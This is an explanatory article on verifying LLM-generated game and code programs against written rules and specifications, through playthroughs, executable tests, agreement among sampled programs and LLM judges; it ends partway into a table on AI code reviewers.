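| Wrong captures, promotions or other effects | 21 |
| Python error that stops the program | 17 |
| Wrong board or starting position | 15 |
| Misuse of the framework | 12 |
| Wrong turn order | 11 |

Several errors recurred. Most of the checkers programs did not enforce the rule that a player who can capture must do so. In three games that begin with an empty board, programs written by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o often declared a winner after the first move. They applied the condition "a player without pieces loses", which is correct later in these games, before the opponent had placed a piece.

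These programs contradict explicit rules, and in each of the cases that recurred across all three models, at least one program got the rule right. Becker and colleagues still acknowledge that their wording may have been unclear. Their counts may also be too favourable, since one ordinary round does not trigger every rule. For example, many games of chess end without a pawn reaching the far side of the board, so they do not test the promotion rule.

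The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on rulebooks this short.

### Rules from the text or from memory

A model that implements chess correctly may have followed the written rules or reproduced a chess program from its training data. Becker and colleagues tried to prevent such reproduction by renaming everything. Tic-tac-toe, for example, became "Peridot", with pieces called A and V.

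Renaming a game is a fairly weak disguise. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models playing tic-tac-toe without its name and with different markers often recognized the game from its rules alone. Recognition dropped sharply only with heavier disguises, such as turning the game into a story.

Changing the rules is a better test, because a program that follows the text then differs from one based on the model's memory of the game. *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* (Becker, Rossato and Tavares, 2025) proposes such a test for six well-known games but has no results yet. The models would receive only the name of a game and a change to it. In one variant of tic-tac-toe, diagonals no longer count, but a player can win by filling a two-by-two square. The plan again involves 108 programs, this time with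 an original version of each game, one with different equipment and one with different rules.

Two short games would be enough to check the tic-tac-toe variant. In one, a player completes a diagonal and the game has to continue. In the other, a player fills a two-by-two square and the game has to end. A program written from memory of standard tic-tac-toe would get both wrong.

### A playthrough, step by step

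Take this short rulebook:

> Two players take turns removing stones from a pile of seven, and A goes first. A player takes one, two or three stones and keeps them, but may not take the same number the opponent just took. The game ends when the pile is empty or the player to move has no legal move. The player with more stones wins. If both have the same number, the player who moved last wins.

Suppose that a model has written a program that is correct except for one line:

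```python
winner = "A" if stones_a > stones_b else "B"
```

This would be fine if ties were impossible, which is easy to believe because seven is an odd number.

**Number the rules.** Every item should describe one thing that a player can observe, so some sentences need splitting:

1. The pile starts with seven stones, and A moves first.
2. The players take turns.
3. A player takes one, two or three stones.
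4. A player may not take the number that the opponent has just taken.
5. The game ends when the pile is empty.
6. The game ends when the player to move has no legal move.
7. The player with more stones wins.
8. If both have the same number, the player who moved last wins.

Playing the game on paper before running any code can help separate gaps in the rulebook from faults in the program. *CoBG* (2026), which presents a system for designing board games, tested 24 rulebooks this way. An assistant built each game strictly from its component list, groups learned it from the rulebook alone, and any component found missing during play was logged as a breakdown.

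**Plan games that trigger every rule.** The tester should write down the required result of each game before running the program, so that a plausible output cannot influence the judgement. Here three games are enough:

| Moves | Rules that decide the ending | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 1, B takes 3, A takes 2, B takes 1 | 5 and 7 | The pile is empty, and B wins 4–3 |
| A takes 2, B takes 1, A takes 2, B takes 1 | 6 and 7 | A cannot take the last stone but wins 4–2 |
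| A takes 2, B takes 3, A takes 1 | 6 and 8 | B cannot take the last stone, the score is 3–3, and A wins |

In the middle game, both players repeat their own previous number, which is legal. A program that treated this as repeating the opponent's number would reject those moves.

The program should reject illegal moves, such as taking 0 or 4 stones at the start. After A takes two stones, it should reject an attempt by B to take two. After each rejection, the pile should be unchanged and it should still be the same player's turn.

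Each attempted illegal move should break only one rule. If A takes two stones and B takes three, two remain. Taking three would then both break rule 4 and exceed the pile, so a rejection does not show whether the program checks the size of the pile. If A takes three and B takes two, two stones also remain, but trying to take three breaks only the pile limit.

**The test games should cover every ending and every tie.** Testers often have to work backwards from the result they want. Seven stones can't be shared equally, so a tie requires three stones for each player and one left in the pile that nobody may take. The third game in the table ends this way, and the program wrongly names B as the winner.

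**Log and replay.** The log should contain every move, the state after it, the program version and, if the game uses dice or shuffled cards, the random seed. After somebody corrects the line, the tester replays all the games, because correcting one rule can break another. Shadarevian and colleagues did this on a larger scale and reproduced 1,540 recorded matches exactly.

### What random play and crash filters miss

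The stone game has only 12 possible playthroughs, so all of them can be listed. The faulty program names the right winner in 11 of them.

Two players who choose legal moves at random reach the tie in one game out of 12 on average, so ten games have a 42% chance of missing it. A thousand games would almost certainly include it, but a crash filter would still not find the error. The game ends with the wrong winner, and the filter checks only that the game runs and ends.

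A program without rule 4 would do even better on such a filter, because no player could ever be left without a legal move and the game would always run until the pile was empty. But if the program enforced rule 4 and lacked rule 6, a player could have an empty list of moves, and the game would crash or hang. Crash filters are good at finding errors that stop play, but they rarely catch errors that only change it, such as the missing forced capture in checkers.

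Random play is still worth running because it takes little effort and finds crashes that a careful tester might never trigger. It only needs a way to determine the required result.

### Agents that play through the screen

Playing thousands of generated games by hand takes too long, so several groups in 2026 had models play them. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents that see the screen and control the game with clicks and key presses. Experts wrote short descriptions of 200 browser games and 1,548 criteria for them, such as enemies moving towards the player. GPT-5.5 then played each generated game and decided which criteria the game met.

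Its verdicts matched those of human players 87.9% of the time, close to the 91.4% rate at which human players agreed with one another. However, an agent can only judge the parts of a game it reaches. In a preliminary test on 118 game levels, the best agent, GPT-5.4, completed 82% of them in at least one of 20 attempts, compared with 92% for people. The gap was widest in platform games, where players have to time their jumps.

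Huang and colleagues also tried to improve games by having an agent play them. This agent, which had no access to the criteria, reported problems to the agent that wrote the code. The resulting games met 66.8% of the criteria, compared with 52.2% for a system that built, ran and inspected its games without playing them. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to finding failures that appear only in play, such as a win condition that never triggers. But their system also stores lessons from earlier games, so playing may not account for the whole difference.

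### Starting from the situation that a rule describes

An agent that plays from the beginning spends most of its time on situations it has already seen. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the running program's internal state. Each test consists of a starting state, a short series of actions and a required result. To test rule 8 in the stone game, it would leave one stone in the pile, give each player three, record that A has just taken one, and check who wins.

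On 100 generated games, this method agreed with human players on up to 92.2% of the requirements. An agent that played each game from the start and had to keep playing until it had covered every requirement reached 58.8% and took more than 16 times as long.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is. The method counts a requirement as met unless a test shows otherwise. The published figures imply that the human players passed about 81% of the requirements, so a checker that approved everything would have scored about the same. By the same calculation, when GPT-5.4 ran the tests, the method found roughly six in ten of the failures that people found, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it found about half. The playing agent often reached no verdict, but when it passed a requirement, it was right 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the new method. Jia and colleagues warn that a pass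 means only that no test exposed a violation.

*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. Its 100 design documents average about 20,000 tokens, ten times the length of a gg-bench rulebook, and 69 testable rules. For each game, a model writes bots, small programs that read the game's state and choose inputs. One bot tries to finish the game normally. Others start from prepared states to test the rules that the normal game did not reach. A separate model then reads the logs and marks each rule as satisfied, violated or unverified.

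Normal play settled only 21.7% of the rules overall and 8.2% of those in the longer documents. Adding the prepared states raised the overall figure to 74.4%. In a controlled comparison, a second round of normal play raised the share of settled rules only from 40.5% to 41.0%, while prepared states raised it to 48.5%. Prepared states also exposed most of the errors. For the six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, normal play revealed violations of at most 0.6% of the rules, and prepared states revealed violations of another 8% to 14%.

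A rule can work from a prepared state that no player can ever reach, for instance because the door to the final level never opens. Only normal play can reveal this, so it is still needed even though it conclusively checks few rules.

The bots can also read values that the screen doesn't show. In one game, running out of oxygen must reduce the ship's hull value to 0. The program displayed the correct screen for a drowned crew but left the hull at 100. An agent that only watched the screen could easily have passed the program.

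These results include recent models, and they show that running is weak evidence that a program follows its specification. Games by the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, passed 98.7% of the checks for building and running but scored 77.0 out of 100 for faithfulness, a score that combines play with inspection of the code and of recorded scenes. Across nine models, average faithfulness fell from 71.1 for the shorter documents to 51.1 for the longer ones, although the programs ran equally often. This fits the expectation that programs miss more of a larger specification, but part of the drop comes from the measurement. The play score counts unverified rules as failures, and the longer documents have more of them. These rules account for about 12 points of the play score's 20-point drop.

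### Rebuilding the game from its rulebook

In all these methods, a person or a model still has to decide whether each result is right. Shadarevian and colleagues automated this step by having a model from a different family write a second program from the rulebook alone. They compared the two programs' behaviour and investigated every difference. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) also had a model turn rules into code, but used the code to plan moves.

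To test what the comparison could detect, Shadarevian and colleagues planted changes in ten of their games, such as removing a legal action or charging a cost one step late. Comparison with the rebuilt programs detected 66 of 68 harmful changes and flagged none of the changes that did not affect play. In both missed cases, the program discarded the newest card instead of the oldest.

The comparison produced 82 alarms on the 50 real games, and people had to investigate each one. Most came from mistakes in the rebuilt program. Some pointed to problems the researchers already knew about, and two revealed new flaws in the rulebooks' wording, including a reference to a "top card" that the text never defined.

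## Turning written rules into executable checks

In a playthrough, someone has to compare the results with the rulebook again after every change to the program. If the rule is written as code, a machine can repeat the comparison thousands of times. But the writer of the check can misread the rule, just as the writer of the program can, and a model that writes both may make the same mistake in both.

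### Four checks for one rule

In the stone game, a player may not take the number of stones that the opponent has just taken. This function receives the moves so far and returns the numbers that the next player may take:

```python
def legal_moves(moves):
    pile = 7 - sum(moves)
    return [n for n in (1, 2, 3) if n <= pile and n not in moves[-1:]]
```

An example test gives one situation and the required answer. After A takes two stones, B may take one or three:

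```python
assert legal_moves([2]) == [1, 3]
```

A property has to hold in every state, but it need not give the full answer. Below, `positions` contains every sequence of one or more moves that legal play can produce:

```python
for moves in positions:
    assert moves[-1] not in legal_moves(moves)
```

There are only 29 such sequences, so a machine can try them all. In a larger game, a tester would try random positions or use a tool that attempts to prove the property.

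A comparison runs two programs on the same inputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers, but a difference does not show which program is wrong:

```python
for moves in positions:
    assert legal_moves(moves) == other_legal_moves(moves)
```

A replay checks the program against recorded behaviour from a trusted source. In this recorded game, the players take two, one, two and one, and the game ends because A may not take the last stone:

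```python
game = [2, 1, 2, 1]
for i, taken in enumerate(game):
    assert taken in legal_moves(game[:i])
assert legal_moves(game) == []
```

Suppose a program is too strict and bans every number taken earlier in the game. It has the required property and passes the example test, because only one move has been made at that point. The replay exposes the error at the third move, when A takes two stones again. Comparing the program with a correct one also exposes the error, but comparing it with one that contains the same error does not.

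If a program lacks the rule altogether, only the last line of the replay fails, because the recorded players never tried an illegal move. A recording is therefore more useful if it lists all the legal moves at every step.

### Learning a game from its rules and recorded play

In *Code World Models*, Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and recordings of five playthroughs with random moves. Gemini had to write a Python program that tracks the state, lists the legal moves, and determines the rewards and when the game ends.

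Each recorded step became a set of tests, which checked whether the program ran without errors and predicted the same next state, legal moves and rewards as the recording. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and wrote a new version. This continued until all the tests passed or Gemini reached its limit of about 500 calls. The software kept earlier versions so that it could abandon one that kept failing. It chose which version to repair next, favouring those that passed many tests or had gone through few repairs.

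Lehrach and colleagues then tested the programs on 10,000 steps from 100 other games:

| Game | Tests passed, recorded games | Tests passed, new games | Average calls to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Connect four | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Generalized chess | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Backgammon | 100% | 99.9% | 17 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% | 6 |
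| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% | 4 |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% | 23 |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% | 144 |
| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% | 500 |

The method worked for all five games in which the players can see everything. Two of those, the generalized versions of chess and tic-tac-toe, were new games that Gemini could not have copied from its training data. The other five games have hidden information. In two of them, bargaining and Hand of war, the programs passed every test from the recorded playthroughs but failed almost 2% of the tests from new ones, so the five recordings had not covered every case.

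Gin rummy was the clear failure. The paper's text gives its figures as 84% and 79%, somewhat higher than those in the table. Lehrach and colleagues blame the game's scoring, which has several stages that depend on one another. When an agent used the faulty program to plan its moves against an opponent with the correct code, it forfeited 94% of the games because it failed to make a legal move.

Gemini also played the games directly, given the same rules and recordings. In generalized chess, it forfeited 189 of 200 games, even though the program it had written for that game passed every test. In this case, at least, the model applied the rules far more reliably by turning them into code once than by consulting the text at every move.

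In a harder version of the task, the recordings contained only what one player could see. In each test, one function inferred the hidden events from the player's observations, and the game program had to reproduce those observations from the inferred events. For bargaining, the programs passed all of these tests on the recorded games but only 67% on new ones.

A replay also assumes that the recorded behaviour is right. If it is not, the tests force the new program to copy the errors.

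### Measuring how often a model disagrees with itself

Most requests for a program come with neither recordings nor a trusted implementation. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore compare a model's programs with one another. For a request d, let Π₁ and Π₂ be two programs that the model writes independently, X a random input and f* the correct function. Incoherence is the probability that the two programs disagree, and error is the probability that one program is wrong:

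I(d) = P(Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X))

E(d) = P(Π₁(X) ≠ f*(X))

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate error probabilities, so

I(d) ≤ 2 · E(d)

An incoherence of 10% therefore means that the error is at least 5%.

A model asked for a program that finds the second largest number in a list might remove duplicates before sorting in 70% of its programs and only sort in the other 30%. If the largest number appears twice in 10% of the lists, the incoherence is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 4.2%, so the error must be at least half that, or 2.1%. The error is 3% if repeats should not count and 7% if they should. If the model only sorts every time, the incoherence is zero, but the error could be zero or 10%, depending on whether repeats should count.

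Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. A model's programs disagreed with one another on 66% of the HumanEval tasks where it made errors and 69% of such MBPP tasks. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92. The disagreement rate is thus a good way to compare models when no correct programs are available.

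Agreement among the programs is weaker evidence of correctness for a single task. When all ten programs agreed, they gave wrong answers on an average of 19% of the inputs in MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks. In HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%. Detection improves slowly as more programs are compared. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 also increased the detection rate from 54% to 81%, because the programs became more varied.

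Valentin and colleagues say their method never raises a false alarm. This follows from their assumption that every request has exactly one correct behaviour, which is not true of ambiguous requests. A disagreement about an ambiguous request is still useful because it shows the user what to clarify.

### When every program is wrong in the same way

Models often choose one reading of an unclear request and stick to it, so they can be consistently wrong. In an example from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026), an MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that contains both numbers and words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests required the largest integer.

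Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 found such consistent errors in about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 11% of MBPP tasks and 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks. The rate rose to over 50% in some cases when the MBPP descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, so the requests that most needed clarification could still produce complete agreement.

Further sampling does not solve this. Both groups use the same formula for the number of programs needed to rule out frequent disagreement:

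k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 29. If 29 programs behave alike on the test inputs, one can be 95% confident that at most 10% of the model's further programs would behave differently. All 29 programs may still be wrong, because their agreement is only evidence that the model's output is consistent.

### Agreement among programs, specifications and tests

An earlier approach adds specifications and tests to the vote. In *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 200 programs, 50 specifications and 100 tests for each problem. Each specification is a pair of Python functions, one that checks whether an input is valid and one that checks whether an output is acceptable for that input.

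Software then runs these against one another. A program agrees with a test if it returns the required output, and with a specification to the extent that its outputs are acceptable. A specification agrees with a test if it accepts the test's input and output. Each item i receives a score fᵢ that makes this sum as small as possible:

α · Σ Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² + (1 − α) · ½ · Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Wᵢⱼ measures the agreement between two items of different kinds, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The left term brings the scores of agreeing items closer together. The right term keeps each score near a starting value yᵢ. In the main variant, yᵢ is higher for items in a large group with the same pattern of agreement. The method selects the program with the highest score.

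On HumanEval, this raised the share of correct first choices from 68.4% to 83.4%, compared with 73.9% for a simpler vote among the programs. The gain on MBPP was smaller, from 66.8% to 73.2%. Surprisingly, the checks themselves were worse than the programs:

| Benchmark | Correct programs | Correct specifications | Correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.4% | 45.9% | 63.8% |
| MBPP | 66.8% | 53.7% | 34.6% |

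The paper's example specification, for the median of a list, is flawed. It requires the number of items at or above the median to equal the number at or below it, which would rule out 2 as the median of [1, 2, 2]. One of the examples in the request is also wrong, giving a median of 15 instead of 8.

Faulty checks can still help if they are wrong in different ways, because each then agrees with few other items. If their errors match, the faulty items agree with each other and score higher. The results suggest this happens. Without ranking, generating five programs instead of one raised the chance of at least one being correct from 68.4% to 83.2%. With ranking, the chance was 83.4% for the top program and 84.5% for the top five, so when the highest-ranked program was wrong, the next four usually were too.

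### Comparing behaviour with the specification

*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements to correct the specification rather than only to choose a program. Its example is a game in which a player erases numbers from a sequence. The player may erase the number in position i if it is not divisible by i + 1, and the program has to decide whether the whole sequence can be erased. The problem statement does not specify whether the remaining numbers move up after a deletion.

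For [1, 3], the answer depends on whether 3 moves to position 1 after the player erases 1, which is allowed because 1 is not divisible by 2. If 3 moves, the player can erase it too, and the answer is "yes". If 3 stays in position 2, the player cannot erase it because it is divisible by 3, and the answer is "no".

BeSpec has a model split the request into numbered clauses and predict how a correct program should behave. A prediction can be much simpler than a full answer. For example, the model might predict that a sequence with one number should give "yes" exactly when that number is odd. Each prediction becomes a Python check. The model also writes 20 programs, and BeSpec runs them on inputs without supplied answers.

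If a program violates a prediction, BeSpec first determines whether the original request requires the predicted behaviour. It checks any examples in the request, then agreement among programs that pass them. If these checks are inconclusive, it queries a model given the request but not the code. It then determines whether the specification or the program is at fault. In the erasing game, it adds a clause stating that the numbers move up after each deletion and has the model write new programs. It can repeat the process up to three times.

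Xu and colleagues tested this on 877 competition problems. The table gives the average share solved over six sets of tests:

| Model | Single attempt | Best competing method | BeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.2% | 35.6% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.3% | 34.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.7% | 64.6% | 70.6% |

Some of BeSpec's gain comes from having 20 programs to choose from. On a sample of 40 problems with Qwen, a simple vote among 20 programs solved about 25% fewer problems than BeSpec. With GPT-5-mini, the vote solved only about 5% fewer, a difference of at most two problems. BeSpec also uses far more tokens than a single attempt, about 105,000 per problem with GPT-5-mini compared with 3,400.

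The predictions were fairly reliable. Among the accepted predictions that Xu and colleagues could check, none of 88 were wrong for GPT-5-mini, 8 of 83 for Qwen and 23 of 104 for GLM. They found that BeSpec improved the specification in 55 of 120 runs and damaged it in 12. Only one of those 12 involved a prediction they had found to be false. In the other 11, the model added a false rule or removed a correct one while trying to repair the text.

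### Tests that copy the program's mistakes

People often ask a coding agent for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects the tests. They collected faulty programs from five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept those whose errors were relatively hard to find. Then they had the models write tests under different conditions. A test counted as finding the fault only if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed it.

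Tests written after the faulty program in the same conversation found about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone found about 25%. When a model received both the description and the code in a fresh session, it did only 1.9 percentage points better than with the code alone, apparently because it relied on the code and made little use of the description.

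Asking models to reason step by step about the code, or to review their own tests, did not help. Their fault detection rate was about 13 points lower than that of models that saw only the description. When a model summarized the code before writing the tests, the rate was about 15 points lower. Summarizing the code is the description step of a round trip, and a faithful summary of a faulty program passes the fault on to the tests.

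Line coverage and test counts would not have revealed the problem. Most of the suites covered more than 95% of the program's lines, and Claude Haiku wrote almost twice as many tests when it reviewed its own work but still found fewer faults. Tests often used an input that triggered the fault but required the wrong output. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports a similar problem with formal specifications, which were wrong because of faulty code more often than they were merely too weak.

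Writing tests without seeing the code is an easy improvement, but tests written this way still missed three quarters of the faults. The faults were deliberately hard to find. Another likely reason is that the same model wrote both the program and the tests from the same description, so it could misread the description and make the same mistake in both.

### Making shared errors less likely

One remedy is to have the model solve a different problem whose answer must be consistent with its answer to the original. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) look for problems that need a different algorithm, such as reading a format instead of writing it. A match is strong evidence of correctness only if each possible behaviour in one problem corresponds to exactly one in the other, and correct solutions correspond to correct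 solutions. Two wrong programs would then match only if their errors corresponded exactly.

In one example from Dai and colleagues, a program must replace the question marks in a text with letters so that the letters of a second text appear in it in order. GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time, while its most common wrong behaviour appeared 23% of the time, so majority voting would have selected the error. A specification that the model often generated accepted both the correct behaviour and this wrong one. Dai and colleagues' tool had the model write one program that lists all valid answers and another that works backwards from an answer to the second texts it could satisfy. By checking these two programs against each other, the tool found a reliable list of answers, which it used to reject the common error and select the correct program.

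Across three models, a successful cross-check raised the probability of choosing a correct program by 16% compared with generated tests, reworded problems and generated specifications. The method probably helps more with faulty algorithms than with misread requests, because a model that misreads the original problem, for example by assuming that repeated numbers should not count, is likely to misread the related problem in the same way.

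Using several models can also help, although their errors are not independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites Hatton's finding that several versions of a program can improve reliability even when they tend to fail together. But adding models does not supply information that the specification leaves out, and the paper also cites Bishop, who identified its ambiguities and omissions as an important source of shared faults.

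An example from the person who made the request can expose a misreading that all the programs share. Xu and colleagues found such a misreading in 10 of the 120 BeSpec runs they examined, and an example supplied with the problem exposed it in all 10. If the request is for the second largest number in a list, an example that requires 3 for [5, 5, 3] would rule out a program that sorts the list without removing duplicates. The person has to think of repeated numbers to write that example, but does not have to read any code.

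## Asking a model whether the code matches the text

A model can also compare a specification with a program directly, without tests, and answer "yes" or "no" to whether they match. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. Using a judge takes few resources and works even for code that nobody can run, but the judge can answer "no" about a correct program (a false rejection) or "yes" about a wrong one (a false acceptance).

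For the specification "return the second largest distinct value in a list that has at least two distinct values", a program that removes duplicates, sorts the list and returns the second largest value is correct. A judge that rejects it because it crashes on an empty list has added a requirement, since the specification excludes such lists. A judge that approves a program that sorts without removing duplicates has overlooked the word "distinct". A false acceptance like this lets a bug through, while a false rejection wastes time and can lead a coding agent to change code that already works.

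### The bias towards finding faults

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) measured how often models recognize correct programs. Jin and Chen showed three models the specification and correct solution for each of more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. In the direct prompt, they asked only for a yes or no. In a longer prompt, they also asked for an explanation, and in the full prompt, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was "no".

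GPT-4o recognized 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs as correct with the direct prompt, 22.0% when it also had to explain its answer, and 11.0% with the full prompt. Jin and Chen think the rate fell because a model asked to justify its verdict and supply a repair tends to assume that something needs repairing.

They describe the decline as consistent across models, but only GPT-4o had large drops. Between the direct and the full prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost at most about 6 percentage points on any benchmark and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 11. Asking for an explanation alone raised Claude's score on MBPP from 56.9% to 66.1%. It also raised Gemini's score on QuixBugs from 72.5% to 75.0%, a difference of only one program.

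### Two prompts that reduce false rejections

Jin and Chen then tried two prompts that do not ask for a repair. With the obligations prompt, the model works in this order:

1. It lists what the specification requires, including edge cases and constraints.
2. It checks the code against each item and marks the item as satisfied or not satisfied.
3. It decides whether the code meets all the essential obligations.

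With the behaviour-comparison prompt, the steps are:

1. The model summarizes what the program should do, including its boundary conditions.
2. It reads the code and describes what the code actually does.
3. It compares the two accounts point by point.

The table gives the share of correct programs that each model recognized:

| Model | Benchmark | Direct | Full | Obligations | Behaviour comparison |
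|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 52.4% | 11.0% | 72.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 63.7% | 30.9% | 48.3% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o | QuixBugs | 62.5% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 59.1% | 53.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 66.5% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | QuixBugs | 72.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 78.0% | 67.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
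| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MBPP | 56.9% | 55.3% | 66.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | QuixBugs | 80.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

Compared with the direct prompt, the new prompts raised 14 of the 18 scores, left one unchanged and lowered three. The largest drop was 15 points, for GPT-4o on MBPP when it had to list obligations. MBPP's specifications are often a single sentence, so a model that has to list edge cases may invent some.

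In the behaviour comparison, the model describes the code, as it does in a round trip, but it can also see the specification. It may then describe what the code should do rather than what it does, as GPT-3.5 did when a function's name revealed its purpose. The claimcheck project tests whether a model avoids this problem when it describes formal statements without seeing the specification.

### Why correct programs are not enough

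A judge that always answers "yes" would score 100% on this measure, so GPT-4o's rise from 52.4% to 85.4% could mean that it read the code more carefully, or only that it approved more readily. If its approval rate for wrong programs also rose by 33 points, it would be no better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

A sound test therefore needs wrong programs too, and a score that counts both errors. One such score is balanced accuracy:

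balanced accuracy = ((1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − false acceptance rate)) / 2

A judge that always says "yes" gets (1 + 0) / 2, or 50%, and so does one that always says "no". A stricter method pairs each correct program with a wrong one and gives credit only if the judge gets both right. Under this rule, the judge that always says "yes" scores zero, and one that tosses a coin scores 25%.

*Delulu* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in programs, uses paired scoring. On its initial set of about 40,000 pairs, GPT-5.2-Codex judged both completions correctly in 56% to 90% of cases. It did best on undefined variables, which a reader can spot without understanding the whole program. Its true ability may be higher, since a model had written the supposedly wrong completions and nobody had yet run them to check. CodeJudgeBench, described in *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of code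 judges, also uses pairs of good and bad answers, which have been verified. It compares 26 judges on code generation, repair and test writing.

The test should also include rewrites that change how a program looks but not what it does. The model's verdict should stay the same, but *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that longer variable names and comments declaring the code correct make judges more likely to approve it. The test should also include correct programs that work in different ways. In *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the checks that coding agents wrote often rejected valid alternatives to the reference program.

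The wording of the question matters as well. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method whose documentation says it ignores case, although the code is case-sensitive. GPT-4.1-mini usually answered "no" incorrectly when asked whether there was an inconsistency, but sometimes answered "no" correctly when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent.

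### Correct and buggy versions of the same program

Jin and Chen corrected the main weakness of their design in a follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026). They paired every correct program with a buggy version and tested five models with the original three prompts. On HumanEval, the three commercial models had these results, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two error rates:

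| Model | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 26.2% | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation | 58.5% | 0.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | Full | 73.2% | 0.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Direct | 25.6% | 8.5% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation | 23.2% | 7.3% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Full | 34.1% | 5.5% | 80.2% |
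| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 26.2% | 2.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation | 34.1% | 1.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Full | 36.0% | 0.6% | 81.7% |

The bias towards finding faults is therefore not just a result of testing only correct programs. With the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs than with the direct prompt but caught only four more buggy ones. On MBPP, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs when asked directly.

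The follow-up did not test the obligations and behaviour-comparison prompts, so it remains unclear whether they also make judges accept more wrong programs. Such scores are also unstable. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in 2025 but 26.2% in the follow-up, while its results on the other two benchmarks barely changed. The follow-up took its HumanEval programs from a different collection, which may explain part of the difference.

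Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for false rejections by main complaint. Almost half cited a supposed flaw in the logic, often without an input that would expose it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the specification, 13% cited a supposed error at a boundary, and 12% were based on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable where the specification was ambiguous.

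When a judge rejects a program and proposes a repair, the repair can help test whether the rejection was right. Jin and Chen ran the original and repaired programs on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if both programs passed and behaved alike, or if the repair broke the program. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejection rate with the full prompt from 46.0% to 8.7% on HumanEval and from 61.2% to 27.2% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose by at most about one percentage point. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which correct programs pass anyway, so someone who already had such tests would have little need for the judge's verdict.

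### Newer judges on changes to a large project

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for recent models and realistic code. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches, or sets of changes, that coding agents had written for Django, a large Python project. The models had access to the reported issue and the whole project, and they could run code and write their own tests. Of the patches, 35 were correct. The other 55 were wrong but had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark for coding agents. Nearly all of these failed a stronger set of tests.

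Each model reviewed every patch at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering:

| Model | Effort | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
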